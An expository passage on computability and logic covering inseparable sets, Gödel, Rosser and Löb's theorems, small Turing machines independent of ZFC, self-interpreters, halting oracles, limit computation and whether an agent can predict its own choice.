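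Let M be a creative set, with p the function for the numbers outside it, and let E be any enumerable set. For each x, the second form gives a program that computes its own index, z, and then p(z). It affirms p(z) if it finds that x is in E, and it affirms nothing else. There are two cases:

- If x is not in E, the program affirms nothing. It therefore affirms no member of M, and so p(z) must be outside M.
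- If x is in E, the program affirms p(z) and no other number. If p(z) were outside M, the program would affirm only numbers outside M, and p(z) would have to be a number that it does not affirm. But it does affirm p(z), so p(z) is in M.

So x is in E exactly when p(z) is in M. Since we can compute z from x, a method for deciding M would also let us decide E.

Not every undecidable set allows patching of this kind. Post constructed a *simple* set, which is enumerable and omits infinitely many numbers, but has a member in common with every register that affirms infinitely many numbers. To build it, we run all the registers side by side. The first time register i affirms a number greater than 2i, we put that number in the set. If register i affirms infinitely many numbers, at least one is greater than 2i, so the register affirms a member of the set. Only registers 0 to n − 1 can contribute a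 number that is 2n or less, so at most n of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n are in the set and at least n + 1 are outside it. Since this holds for every n, the set omits infinitely many numbers.

If a predictor is sound about membership of a simple set, it can answer "not a member" only finitely many times. We can always add one more correct answer by hand, but no computable function supplies a new one for every sound predictor. If one did, we could apply it repeatedly and obtain infinitely many. The existence of the function c is therefore a stronger result than the fact that no register answers every affirmation question.

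### Inseparable sets and extensions of U

So far we have required V to be right about registers that run forever as well as those that halt. We could require less and look for a register that gives the correct verdict whenever there is one and may give any verdict when there is none. It could affirm 22, the code of (5, 1), even though L never gives a verdict on 1. Such a register *extends* U, and one that always halted would be a total extension of U.

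We already know that no total extension exists, because it would supply every verdict missing from D. We can also compute, for any given extension, a number on which it gives no verdict. Let B be the set of every x such that register x denies x. A and B are disjoint, and both are enumerable. A total extension of U would separate them. Run on the code of (x, x), it would affirm for every x in A, deny for every x in B, and do one or the other for every remaining x.

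The two sets are *effectively inseparable*. This means that there is a computable function h(i, j) such that if register i affirms every member of A, register j affirms every member of B, and the registers affirm no number in common, then neither register affirms h(i, j).

To compute h(i, j), we write a program that takes x and runs registers i and j on it alternately, one step at a time. If register i affirms first, the program denies x. If register j affirms first, the program affirms x. Let k be the program's index, and let h(i, j) = k. If register i affirmed k, register j would not, so program k would deny k. That would put k in B, so register j would have to affirm it. If register j affirmed k, register i would not, so program k would affirm k. That would put k in A, so register i would have to affirm it. Both cases are impossible, so neither register affirms k.

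Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, lists a more general form of this pair among the standard examples. For any two disjoint, non-empty enumerable sets of outputs, the programs that produce an output in the first set when run on their own index are effectively inseparable from those that produce one in the second. A and B are the case in which the first set contains only 1 and the second contains every other number. Another of Cheng's examples is the pair of provable and refutable sentences of arithmetic, which connects the subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

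Let T be any register that extends U. Let register i affirm x when T affirms the code of (x, x), and let register j affirm x when T denies that code. Because T agrees with U wherever U gives a verdict, register i affirms every member of A and register j affirms every member of B. The two registers never affirm the same number, because T gives at most one verdict on each code. So neither register affirms k = h(i, j), and T is therefore stumped on the code of (k, k). We can compute this code from T's index.

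## How being stumped differs from being unprovable or paradoxical

Logicians call a problem undecidable if no machine solves it in every case. They also call a sentence undecidable if a particular theory can neither prove nor refute it. Discussions of self-reference often mix both of these up with machines that never halt and with sentences such as "This sentence is not true". These are four separate conditions, and they apply to different things:

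| Condition | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stumped | one register and one number | L on 3 |
| Undecidable problem | an infinite family of questions | "Does register i affirm x?", for all i and x |
| Independent sentence | one sentence and one theory | a theory's statement of its own consistency |
| Paradoxical sentence | one sentence that refers to truth | "This sentence is not true" |

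L is stumped on 3, but the case is neither undecidable nor paradoxical. We can prove from L's table that L does not affirm 3, and other registers give the right answer.

### Single questions

A single yes-or-no question cannot be an undecidable problem. For example, the question of whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes has a true answer. One machine always outputs yes and another always outputs no, so one of them gives that answer, even if no one knows which.

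The same holds for any finite list of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. For each set there is a register that stores the answers and looks them up, and one of these registers is right about all ten. A problem counts as decidable as long as a correct register exists, even if nobody can identify it, so only a problem with infinitely many questions can be undecidable.

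### Gödel's theorem from the stumping result

A formal theory has axioms and rules of inference. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* explains that a proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A theory *refutes* a statement if it proves the statement's negation. It is *consistent* if it never both proves and refutes the same statement, and *complete* if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. A *sound* theory, like a sound register, is never wrong, so everything it proves is true.

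Let F be a theory with two properties. First, a machine can check whether a text is a proof in F. Second, whenever a register halts on a number, F proves which answer the register gave. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers, has both properties. It can express statements about registers because we can code tables and tapes as numbers.

Suppose F is sound and proves every true statement of the form "register i does not affirm x". We could then build a register that takes the code of (i, x) and alternates between running register i on x and searching all possible texts, in order, for a proof in F that register i does not affirm x. It affirms if the run ends in yes and denies if it finds a proof. One of these must happen, and since F is sound, the answer is correct. This register would answer every affirmation question, which no register can do.

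So a sound F fails to prove some true statement of this form. F does not refute the statement either, because its negation is false. The statement is therefore *independent* of F, meaning that F neither proves nor refutes it. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for sound theories.

F misses infinitely many such statements. If it missed only finitely many, we could store them in the register as a list of extra cases to deny, and the register would again answer every affirmation question.

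The recursion theorem gives a specific example. Let G be a register, with index g, that ignores its input, searches for a proof in F of "register g does not affirm 0", and affirms if it finds one. If F proved this statement, G would affirm 0 and the statement would be false. A sound F therefore does not prove it, so G searches forever and the statement is true.

The statement about G is true exactly when F does not prove it, which is the property Gödel gave his own sentence in 1931. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) also explains Gödel's sentence through computability. G is stumped on 0, and the statement about G is independent of F. L is stumped on 3, but F can easily prove that L never halts on 3, so a machine can be stumped without the corresponding statement being independent.

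Turing described his conclusions about what any machine can decide as only "superficially similar" to Gödel's theorem about what a given theory can prove.

### Rosser's theorem: consistency instead of soundness

Half of the argument about G needs only the assumption that F is consistent, which is weaker than assuming that F is sound. If F proved "register g does not affirm 0", G would affirm 0. F can prove the result of any finite run, so it would also prove that G affirms 0, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove the statement.

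But a consistent theory might still refute it. Let F+ be F with the extra axiom "register g affirms 0". If F is consistent, so is F+, because a contradiction in F+ would give a proof in F that G does not affirm 0. Yet F+ proves that G halts, when G actually runs forever.

*Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) describes how a theory can go wrong in this way. The theory's axioms may also hold in a structure that contains "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, a machine that actually runs forever can halt after a nonstandard number of steps.

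Gödel ruled this out by assuming *ω-consistency*. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving that each of 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks it. F+ is not ω-consistent, because it proves that G affirms at some step but also proves, for each particular step, that G does not affirm then. ω-consistency is weaker than soundness and stronger than consistency.

In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if we use a different sentence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proves this using Turing machines in a blog post, *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. He had worried that the step from Gödel's theorem to Rosser's might have no explanation in terms of computer programs. After he published the proof, a reader pointed out a similar argument in a 1967 textbook by Kleene.

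Aaronson's proof uses what he calls the *consistent guessing problem*. A register that solved this problem would be a total extension of U. It would always halt, giving the right verdict where there is one and guessing where there is none. We have already seen that no such register exists.

Now suppose that F is consistent and either proves or refutes every statement of the form "register i affirms x". Then we can build a register that searches for a proof or a refutation and answers accordingly. There are three cases:

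- If register i affirms x, F proves this. Being consistent, F does not also refute it, so the search ends in yes.
- If register i denies x, F proves that the run ended in no and so refutes the statement. The search ends in no.
- If register i runs forever on x, F proves or refutes the statement, perhaps wrongly. Either answer is acceptable.

The search would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which is impossible. So if F is consistent, at least one of these statements is independent of it. The argument does not need F to be sound, because false proofs about registers that run forever do not invalidate it.

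Guessing consistently requires less than deciding whether machines halt. A device that decided the halting problem could guess consistently by checking whether the register halts and running it only if it does. But Taylor (2024) explains in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that a device could guess consistently without being able to decide the halting problem. A commenter on Taylor's post adds that a device can guess consistently if and only if it can compute some structure in which the axioms of Peano arithmetic hold. That structure may contain nonstandard numbers, so it may be wrong about which registers halt.

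### Small machines that ZFC cannot settle

We have just argued that if F is consistent, G never affirms 0. Theories such as Peano arithmetic can prove this implication about themselves. If such an F also proved its own consistency, it would prove "register g does not affirm 0", which F does not prove if it is consistent. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

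It applies to ZFC, the set theory that mathematicians usually take as the foundation of their subject. ZFC stands for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, and ZF is the same theory without that axiom. We can build a machine that starts on a blank tape, works through every proof in ZFC, and halts if it reaches a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. (To conclude that ZFC does not wrongly prove that the machine halts, we again need more than consistency.)

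Such machines can be surprisingly small. In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published one with 7,910 states, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the improvements since then. These are the main ones:

| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 1,919, then 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
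| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The record is therefore 215 states. Like the two-state machine for P, these machines use two tape symbols, so the 215-state machine's table has only 430 entries. Reshetnikov used Claude to produce a proof that the proof-checking program Rocq can verify. The first machine had weaker support because it depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. For comparison, Aaronson also announced, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, a 4,888-state machine by Yedidia that halts only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes.

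Part of the reduction came from choosing simpler axioms. The machine can search any theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The list uses ZF, since the axiom of choice makes no difference to which machines the theory can prove never halt. Wade's 432-state machine also leaves out the axiom of regularity. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mathstodon that the theory behind Glazer's machine seems to need only one axiom schema, a pattern that generates infinitely many axioms.

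These machines show how an undecidable problem differs from an independent sentence. Only finitely many machines have 215 states, so some finite table correctly lists whether each one halts on a blank tape, which makes the problem decidable. Yet if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the right answer for the record machine.

For the same reason, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215). The *busy beaver number* BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes on a blank tape. If ZFC proved that BB(215) was some number b, it could also prove that the record machine was still running after b steps, and therefore that it never halts. Researchers have proved the value of BB(5) by methods available in ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Aaronson conjectured that this n is at most 20.

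Independence also depends on the theory. If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC, the new theory proves at once that the 215-state machine never halts. But the new theory cannot settle whether some other machine halts, much as a patched predictor has a new contrarian. theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a report of a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent, and therefore that this machine never halts, so the machine does not lower the record for ZFC.

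### The liar and the diagonal lemma

The *liar* is the sentence "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference* explains that if the liar is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true.

The diagonal register D seems to be in the same position as the liar sentence when it runs on its own index, since yes and no are both wrong there. D avoids the contradiction by running forever. Calling the liar neither true nor false does not rescue it in the same way, because then it is not true, which is just what it claims, so it seems to be true after all. D would have the same trouble only if it affirmed whenever U ran forever, and no register can turn U's failure to answer into a yes in this way. "Register d affirms d" is therefore false, and no paradox arises.

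Paradox does not require direct self-reference. In 1985 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But then every sentence after the next one would be untrue, which would make the next one true. So none of them can be true, but that makes the first one true, which is a contradiction. Being stumped does not require self-reference either, since L's table contains nothing about L.

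To see what happens to the liar in a formal theory, we need sentences of arithmetic that behave as if they referred to themselves. The *diagonal lemma* supplies them. Write #ψ for the code number of a sentence or formula ψ. For any formula φ(x) in the language of F, there is a sentence ψ such that F proves

ψ if and only if φ(#ψ).

The proof resembles the direct proof of the recursion theorem:

1. Let diag be the computable function that takes the number of any formula α(x) to the number of the sentence α(#α), which applies the formula to its own number.
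2. Let β(x) be the formula φ(diag(x)).
3. Let ψ be the sentence β(#β). By the definition of β, this is φ(diag(#β)).
4. But diag(#β) is the number of β(#β), which is #ψ. F can carry out this computation, so it proves that ψ holds if and only if φ(#ψ) does.

The formula β applied to its own number plays the part of S(a, a), the program a with the number a written into it.

Suppose that arithmetic had a formula True(x) such that F proved "True(#ψ) if and only if ψ" for every sentence ψ. The lemma would give a sentence λ for which F proves "λ if and only if not True(#λ)". F would then prove that λ is true if and only if it is not, so F would be inconsistent. This is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

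If we replace truth with provability, the contradiction disappears. Arithmetic can define "F proves the sentence with number x", so the lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is sound, this sentence is true but unprovable in F.

In *Burden of Proof*, an interview with Simply Charly, Smullyan describes another proof of Gödel's theorem, which compares truth with provability. Arithmetic can define which of its sentences are provable in F but not which are true, so the two sets must differ. If F proves only true sentences of arithmetic, some true sentence must therefore be unprovable in F.

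### Self-confirming sentences and registers

The liar and D both undermine themselves. Sentences and registers that confirm themselves behave differently, and they separate the four conditions further.

The *truth-teller* is the sentence "This sentence is true". We can call it either true or false without contradiction, but nothing seems to settle which it is.

The register closest to the truth-teller, E, computes its own index, e, runs U on the code of (e, x) and repeats the verdict. Like C, the version of D without the reversal, E could consistently answer yes or no, but the step-counting argument shows that it runs forever, in this case on every number. The question "Does register e affirm x?" therefore has a settled answer, no, while the truth-teller has none.

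In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about a similar case for provability. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence that holds exactly when F proves it. Is this sentence provable? As Smullyan told Simply Charly, it is either both true and provable or neither. It looks like another truth-teller, with nothing to decide between the two. But the German logician Martin Löb answered the question in 1955: the sentence is provable. His answer led to a more general result, *Löb's theorem*, which holds for Peano arithmetic, ZFC and similar theories:

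*If F proves "if F proves φ, then φ", then F proves φ.*

By Löb's theorem, F proves "if F proves φ, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. This may be surprising, since the statement only expresses trust in F's proofs. When φ is "0 = 1", the statement is equivalent to the claim that F is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

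1. Suppose F proves "if F proves φ, then φ". Let F* be F with "not φ" as an extra axiom.
2. F* proves that F does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would hold.
3. If F* were inconsistent, "not φ" would lead to a contradiction in F, so F would prove φ. F* can prove this fact, and together with step 2 it shows that F* proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, F* is inconsistent.
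5. So F proves φ.

Let Y be a register, with index y, that ignores its input, searches for a proof in F that register y affirms 0, and affirms if it finds one. Let φ be the statement "register y affirms 0". F can prove "if F proves φ, then φ", because Y goes through all texts in order and affirms if it reaches a proof of φ. By Löb's theorem, F proves φ. Y therefore finds a proof and affirms 0.

We did not have to assume that F is sound, because if a proof exists, Y finds it and affirms, which makes the statement true.

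E and Y both affirm if they find that they affirm, but E runs forever and Y halts. E must first complete a run of itself, which would have to finish before E's own run did. Y needs only a finite proof about its run, which can be much shorter than the run because it doesn't have to trace every step. The same reasoning applies to agents that look for proofs about their own actions.

Löb's theorem also explains why provability cannot serve as a formal account of what is knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1963 theorem by the American logician Richard Montague about theories with a predicate for knowability. Suppose such a theory includes basic arithmetic and contains four principles:

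- Whatever is knowable is true.
- That principle is itself knowable.
- The theorems of arithmetic are knowable.
- Whatever follows from knowable sentences by a conditional is knowable.

Montague showed that the theory is then inconsistent. His argument starts from a sentence equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself is unknowable. Provability in a consistent F avoids this result because F does not prove the first principle for every sentence. If it did, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including "0 = 1".

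## Which changes to the machine remove the gap, and what they cost

Every sound register leaves some affirmation questions unanswered. The diagonal argument that proves this depends on five premises, so the argument fails only for a machine that violates at least one of them. Such a machine might always halt, consult an outside source, revise its answers, or be given only some of the questions.

### Languages in which every program halts

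The most direct remedy is a programming language in which no program can run forever. Gödel published one, now called System T, in 1958. Its programs work with natural numbers and functions. They can repeat a step only in a loop, and they must compute the number of repetitions before the loop starts.

Such a language can still be powerful. System T can compute Ackermann's function, which we can write as a table with rows and columns numbered from 0. Row 0 is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each later row starts with the number in column 1 of the row above. For any other entry, we take the number to its left and copy the entry in that column of the row above. The entries grow so fast that the one in row 4, column 2 has 19,729 digits.

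But System T cannot interpret itself, as Robert Harper proves in a textbook chapter, *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*. We number its programs as we numbered registers. Suppose one of them is an interpreter, which takes two numbers p and x and returns program p's output on x. Then System T also contains a program that takes x and adds 1 to program x's output on x. Like every System T program, this one always halts, so when given its own number it would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns. This is impossible, so the interpreter cannot exist.

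This gives up the fifth premise, that D is on the list. The missing interpreter always halts, and we can write it in any ordinary language. We can also write it in System F, a stronger language in which every program halts, but System F has no interpreter for its own numbered programs. According to Harper, the trade-off is inescapable, and any language that guarantees that every program halts leaves out some computable functions that always have a value.

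### Typed codes

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, an always-halting language that extends System F. Many computer scientists had mistakenly taken the result above to mean that no always-halting language could interpret itself in any sense.

Every program in F-omega has a *type*, which specifies what it accepts and produces. A type checker rejects any program that applies a function to an input of the wrong type. In Harper's proof, all codes are numbers, so they all have the same type. In Brown and Palsberg's system, the type of a code depends on the type of the program it represents, so a code for a number has a different type from a code for a function.

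This blocks the diagonal program, which takes a code x, recovers the function it represents, and applies that function to x. Suppose the function accepts inputs of type σ. Then x must have type σ, because it is the input, but it must also have the type "code for a function that accepts σ". So σ would have to contain itself as a proper part, which no finite type can do.

F-omega also has functions that accept inputs of many types, so this simple argument does not cover every version of the diagonal program. But if the type checker accepted one of the other versions, that program would have to produce a result different from itself when given its own code as input. Since the interpreter exists and every accepted program halts, the type checker must reject all such versions. So the fourth premise, that a program can take its own code as input, fails.

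Érdi (2015) explains the simplest form of the interpreter in slides about the paper. A code has to be data, with no computation left to do, so an unfinished program cannot serve as its own code. Brown and Palsberg put a marker in front of every function that a program applies. In outline, the program double(3) becomes "given m, m(double)(3)", which does nothing until it receives a value for m. The interpreter supplies the function that returns its input unchanged as m, so m(double) becomes double and the program becomes double(3) again, ready to run.

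This is arguably a weak kind of interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that practically any always-halting language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under this definition, and he wrote one for System T. Bauer said that he had abused the definition and that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter had structural properties that his lacked. For example, their more elaborate codes let an F-omega program measure the size of the program that a code represents. He asked for a better definition that captured these properties.

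Part of the difficulty is that "interpreter" has two meanings. In Érdi's example, one kind of interpreter turns the text "3 + 5" into the program 3 + 5, which the language then runs. The other kind turns it into the text "8". Brown and Palsberg call the second kind a self-evaluator in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (2017). Their F-omega interpreter is of the first kind.

Even the second kind can be trivial. In the master's thesis *A study in meta*, Verkleij codes each program as a pair containing an ordinary code for the program and an ordinary code for its final result. The evaluator only has to look up the second half, because whoever prepared the pair has already computed the result.

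The original obstacle returns whenever all codes have the same type, whatever that type is. Verkleij generalises Bauer's proof of this, which uses the diagonal program to give every operation a fixed point. Adding 1 would then have a fixed point, which is impossible because no number equals itself plus 1.

Real interpreters receive programs as text, check the types themselves, and return an error message if the check fails. Ding and Zhang (2024) show in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that F-omega cannot contain an interpreter like this for itself if F-omega can also join the code of a function to an input to make the code of a new program. With such an interpreter, a program that interprets "x applied to x" would pass the type check, because x is only text and any type error occurs inside the text. F-omega can therefore interpret itself only if something outside the interpreter has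 already checked the types.

### Halting oracles

A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that takes the code of a pair (i, x) and determines at once whether register i halts on x. Turing introduced oracles in 1939 and said little about what they were, except that they could not be machines.

An *oracle register* is a register that can also consult this device. One such register answers every affirmation question about ordinary registers. It uses the oracle to check whether register i halts on x. If not, it denies; otherwise, it runs register i on x and reports the verdict. U runs forever on 39, the code of (5, 3), but this oracle register correctly denies.

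A list of numbers could replace the oracle. *Undecidability everywhere?* (Svozil, 1995) considers a version of the busy beaver number, the longest time that any halting program of n bits runs. An ordinary machine that could compute this number, or any larger one, for every n could decide whether a program halts by running it for that long. So no computable function gives an upper bound on these times for every n.

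The original argument does not apply to the oracle register, because the D we would build from it is not an ordinary register. But oracle registers also have finite tables, with "consult the oracle" as one more kind of instruction, so we can list them. One of them, U′, can imitate all the others by passing their questions to the oracle. The list also contains the diagonal register for U′, so U′ fails on some number too. The oracle does not help, because it only answers questions about ordinary registers.

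The diagonal argument *relativises*, meaning that it still works if every machine has access to the same oracle. This is because it requires that machines can be numbered, simulate one another and reverse verdicts, but does not depend on what a single instruction can do.

The halting oracle does not settle in general whether register i is total. An oracle register can check whether register i halts on 0, 1, 2 and so on. For L, it finds that the register does not halt on 1 and can answer no. For P, every reply is yes, so the search never ends. Turing's question of whether a machine is circle-free is equally hard.

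A second oracle that decides which oracle registers halt could determine whether this search ends. But the registers that use the second oracle have their own universal register, which fails on some number in the same way. We can add a third oracle and a fourth, and each answers questions that the earlier ones could not, but none answers every question about the registers that use it.

### Answers that can change

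A machine could also give provisional answers. A *trial-and-error procedure* keeps producing guesses, and its answer is the guess it settles on, if it ever settles. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described such procedures in 1965, in separate papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

One such procedure classifies every ordinary register correctly. Given i and x, it outputs "silent" as a provisional answer and starts running register i on x. If the register halts, the procedure replaces "silent" with the register's verdict, so its answer changes at most once. For P on 3, the answer changes to "no" after five steps. For L on 3, it correctly stays "silent" forever.

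This change drops the first premise, that a yes rules out a later no, but then we never learn when a guess of "silent" is final. If the procedure could always announce that its guess would not change again, we could wait for the announcement and so decide the halting problem.

A family of questions is *limit computable* if some trial-and-error procedure settles on the right answer to each of them. These are exactly the families that a register with a halting oracle can decide, a result that the logician Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959. The proof has two directions:

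- Suppose we have a trial-and-error procedure that always settles. After each guess, we ask the oracle whether a program that searches for a later change of guess would ever halt. When the reply is no, we know that the current guess is final.
- Suppose we have an oracle register that always halts. At stage t, we imitate it for t steps without the oracle, and assume that an ordinary register halts only if it does so within t steps. A halting run consults the oracle finitely many times, so from some stage on all the assumed replies are correct and the guess stops changing.

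An ordinary machine that is allowed to revise its answers by trial and error has the power of a machine with a halting oracle, but we can't tell when its answer is final.

The diagonal argument applies again if the machines being judged can also revise their answers. A *reviser* is a program that produces an endless series of yes-or-no guesses about each number. Let J be a reviser that judges the others. At each stage, J repeats the guess that reviser i made about x at the previous stage. If reviser i settles on an answer about x, J settles on the same answer.

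By the recursion theorem, some reviser K computes its own index and always guesses the opposite of J's current guess about K. J's current guess is K's previous one, so K reverses its own last guess at every stage. K and J therefore both alternate between yes and no forever. A reviser that never settles is the counterpart of a register that runs forever.

No better judge is possible. Suppose J′ settles on the right answer to every question of the form "Does reviser i settle on yes for x?" Its contrarian makes the opposite guess at every stage and so settles on the opposite answer, which makes J′ wrong about the contrarian. Limiting the number of changes does not help, because if J′ changes its guess at most ten times, so does its contrarian.

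Trial and error has another limit, which Svozil cites from Gold's work on learning. A learner sees an unknown function's values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and keeps guessing which program produces them. Gold proved that for every mechanical learner there is a total computable function for which it never settles on a correct program.

We can prove this by building a sequence of 0s and 1s that a given learner fails to learn. We show the learner 0s until it guesses a program that outputs 0 at the next place, then put a 1 there and repeat. If the learner could learn every computable sequence, it would eventually learn any sequence that continued with 0s forever, so each run of 0s would end. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the learner would make infinitely many wrong guesses about it and never settle on a correct program.

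### Smaller classes of machine

We could keep ordinary registers and final answers but ask about fewer machines, such as those with two states and a tape of ten cells, each blank or holding a stroke. Such a machine has 2 × 10 × 2^10 = 20,480 arrangements of state, position and tape. If it is still running after 20,480 steps, it has repeated an arrangement and will loop forever. So a register can decide whether each of these machines halts.

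That register needs room to copy the ten cells and count to 20,480, so it needs more than ten cells. The same method works in principle for any real computer, since its memory is finite. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has more than 2^8,000,000,000 possible arrangements, and no one could wait for the count to finish. Svozil notes that the question is then whether a finite predictor can finish its simulation soon enough to be useful.

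Even with an unlimited tape, the halting problem is decidable if the machines' tables are small enough. According to *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015), it is decidable for machines with two states and two symbols, the class that contains both P and L. Therefore, no machine in this class is universal. Outside such classes, we can still determine whether many individual programs halt, as we did for L on 3.

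### Typical programs

Even if no method works for every program, one might work for nearly all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that one does for a common kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape extends forever to the right from a left end. The machine has n ordinary states and one halting state, reads and writes 0s and 1s, and starts at the left end of a tape full of 0s. If it tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation stops, which Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count as halting.

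A table has 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry specifies one of n + 1 next states, one of two symbols to write and one of two directions to move, which makes 4(n + 1) possibilities for each entry. So there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states, or 20,736 when n is 2. A set of programs has *asymptotic probability one* if the share of n-state programs that belong to it approaches 100% as n grows.

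The method is to run an n-state program for at most n steps. If it halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state, we have the answer. Otherwise the method gives no answer. It never makes a mistake, and the proof that it nearly always gives an answer has three steps:

1. As n grows, the share of programs that repeat a state within any fixed number of steps approaches zero, because there are so many states to choose from.
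2. Until a program repeats a state, each step uses a new entry in its table. Half of the possible entries move left and half move right, so across all programs the position behaves like a *random walk*, which goes left or right with equal probability at each step.
3. The mathematician George Pólya proved that a random walk of this kind eventually falls off the end with probability one.

Exactly half of all programs fall off on their first step. When n is large, about another eighth fall off on the third step, after moving right, left and left. The rest fall off more slowly, and the random walk takes more than 6,000 steps before 99% of all programs have fallen off. The theorem is therefore about machines with very many states.

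The method works because nearly all programs in this model fail trivially, by falling off the end of the tape. The result therefore depends heavily on the model. If falling off counted as halting, nearly all programs would halt. A tape that extends in both directions has no end to fall off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open. They called the dependence on the model unsatisfactory. In any of these models, we can recognise the programs whose tables never mention the halting state. Their share approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, and none of them halts.

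*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves the opposite result for *optimal* programming languages. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. For such a language, every algorithm for the halting problem, including those that toss coins, gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer.

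The proof uses the number H of halting programs with at most n bits. Anyone who knows n and H can run all programs of at most n bits until H of them have halted, and conclude that the rest never will. They can then find a text that none of these programs outputs. Any description of H must therefore take up about n bits, since a much shorter one would give a program of at most n bits that outputs that text.

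Suppose an algorithm fails on only one program in 2^d. We can run it until it has answered for all but that share, and count how often it answers "halts". This count differs from H by at most about 2^(n − d), so we can write the correction in about n − d bits. That would give a description of H about d bits shorter than n, which is impossible if d is large.

| Machines or languages | Can a method decide halting for nearly all programs? |
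|---|---|
| One-way tape, any finite set of symbols | yes (Hamkins and Miasnikov) |
| Half of an infinite grid of cells | yes (Hamkins and Miasnikov) |
| Whole grid with one broken cell that stops the machine | yes (Hamkins and Miasnikov) |
| Two-way tape | still open in 2015 (Bienvenu and colleagues) |
| Optimal languages | no (Bienvenu and colleagues) |

A high success rate does not make the hard cases easier. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that we can spread out the members of any undecidable set of numbers by multiplying the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on. The share of numbers that belong to the new set then approaches zero, so a register that always answers "not a member" is right nearly every time, but the new set is just as hard to decide as the old one. Even a method that succeeds on nearly all programs has a contrarian, however rare contrarians are.

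### The exact scope of the claim

"No system can avoid such cases" is true of any system of procedures that meets four conditions:

- The procedures have codes that they can all take as inputs.
- One of them answers affirmation questions about every procedure in the system, including itself, and is never wrong.
- For any procedure in the system, the system also contains one that runs it on the code of (x, x) and reverses the answer.
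- A procedure's answer to a question is either a yes or a no, and never both.

The procedures need not be mechanical, so the claim covers registers with any oracle. It also covers revisers, if we count the guess a reviser settles on as its answer. In every such system, the procedure that answers affirmation questions leaves at least one unanswered.

The claim does not apply to verdicts from outside the system, such as those from the halting oracle or a register that decides questions about ten-cell machines. The unanswered question depends on the procedure used, and another procedure may answer it correctly, so the claim does not imply that some question is unanswerable in every system.

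## Can an agent predict its own decision?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options, A and B, and first reads a prediction of its choice. If it always chooses the option that wasn't predicted, no prediction it reads can be correct. The agent is a contrarian like the register Z, but it doesn't have to run the predictor itself, since someone else can give it the prediction.

### Four premises that conflict

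A philosophical blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next. One of its subjects is Bob, who likes to rebel. The machine predicts Bob's actions as accurately as anyone else's unless he sees the prediction, in which case he does something else. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

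If Bob is choosing between A and B, these four premises cannot all be true:

1. The prediction always arrives before the act.
2. The agent can read it.
3. The agent does the opposite of any prediction it reads before acting.
4. The prediction is correct.

Any three of them can hold together. Suppose that Bob chooses A whenever he has no prediction to defy:

| Premise we drop | A case in which the other three hold |
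|---|---|
| 1 | Bob chooses A. The machine then prints "A", and he reads it too late to change anything. |
| 2 | The machine prints "A", the researchers lock the printout in a drawer, and Bob chooses A. |
| 3 | The machine prints "A". Bob reads it, doesn't feel like rebelling, and chooses A. |
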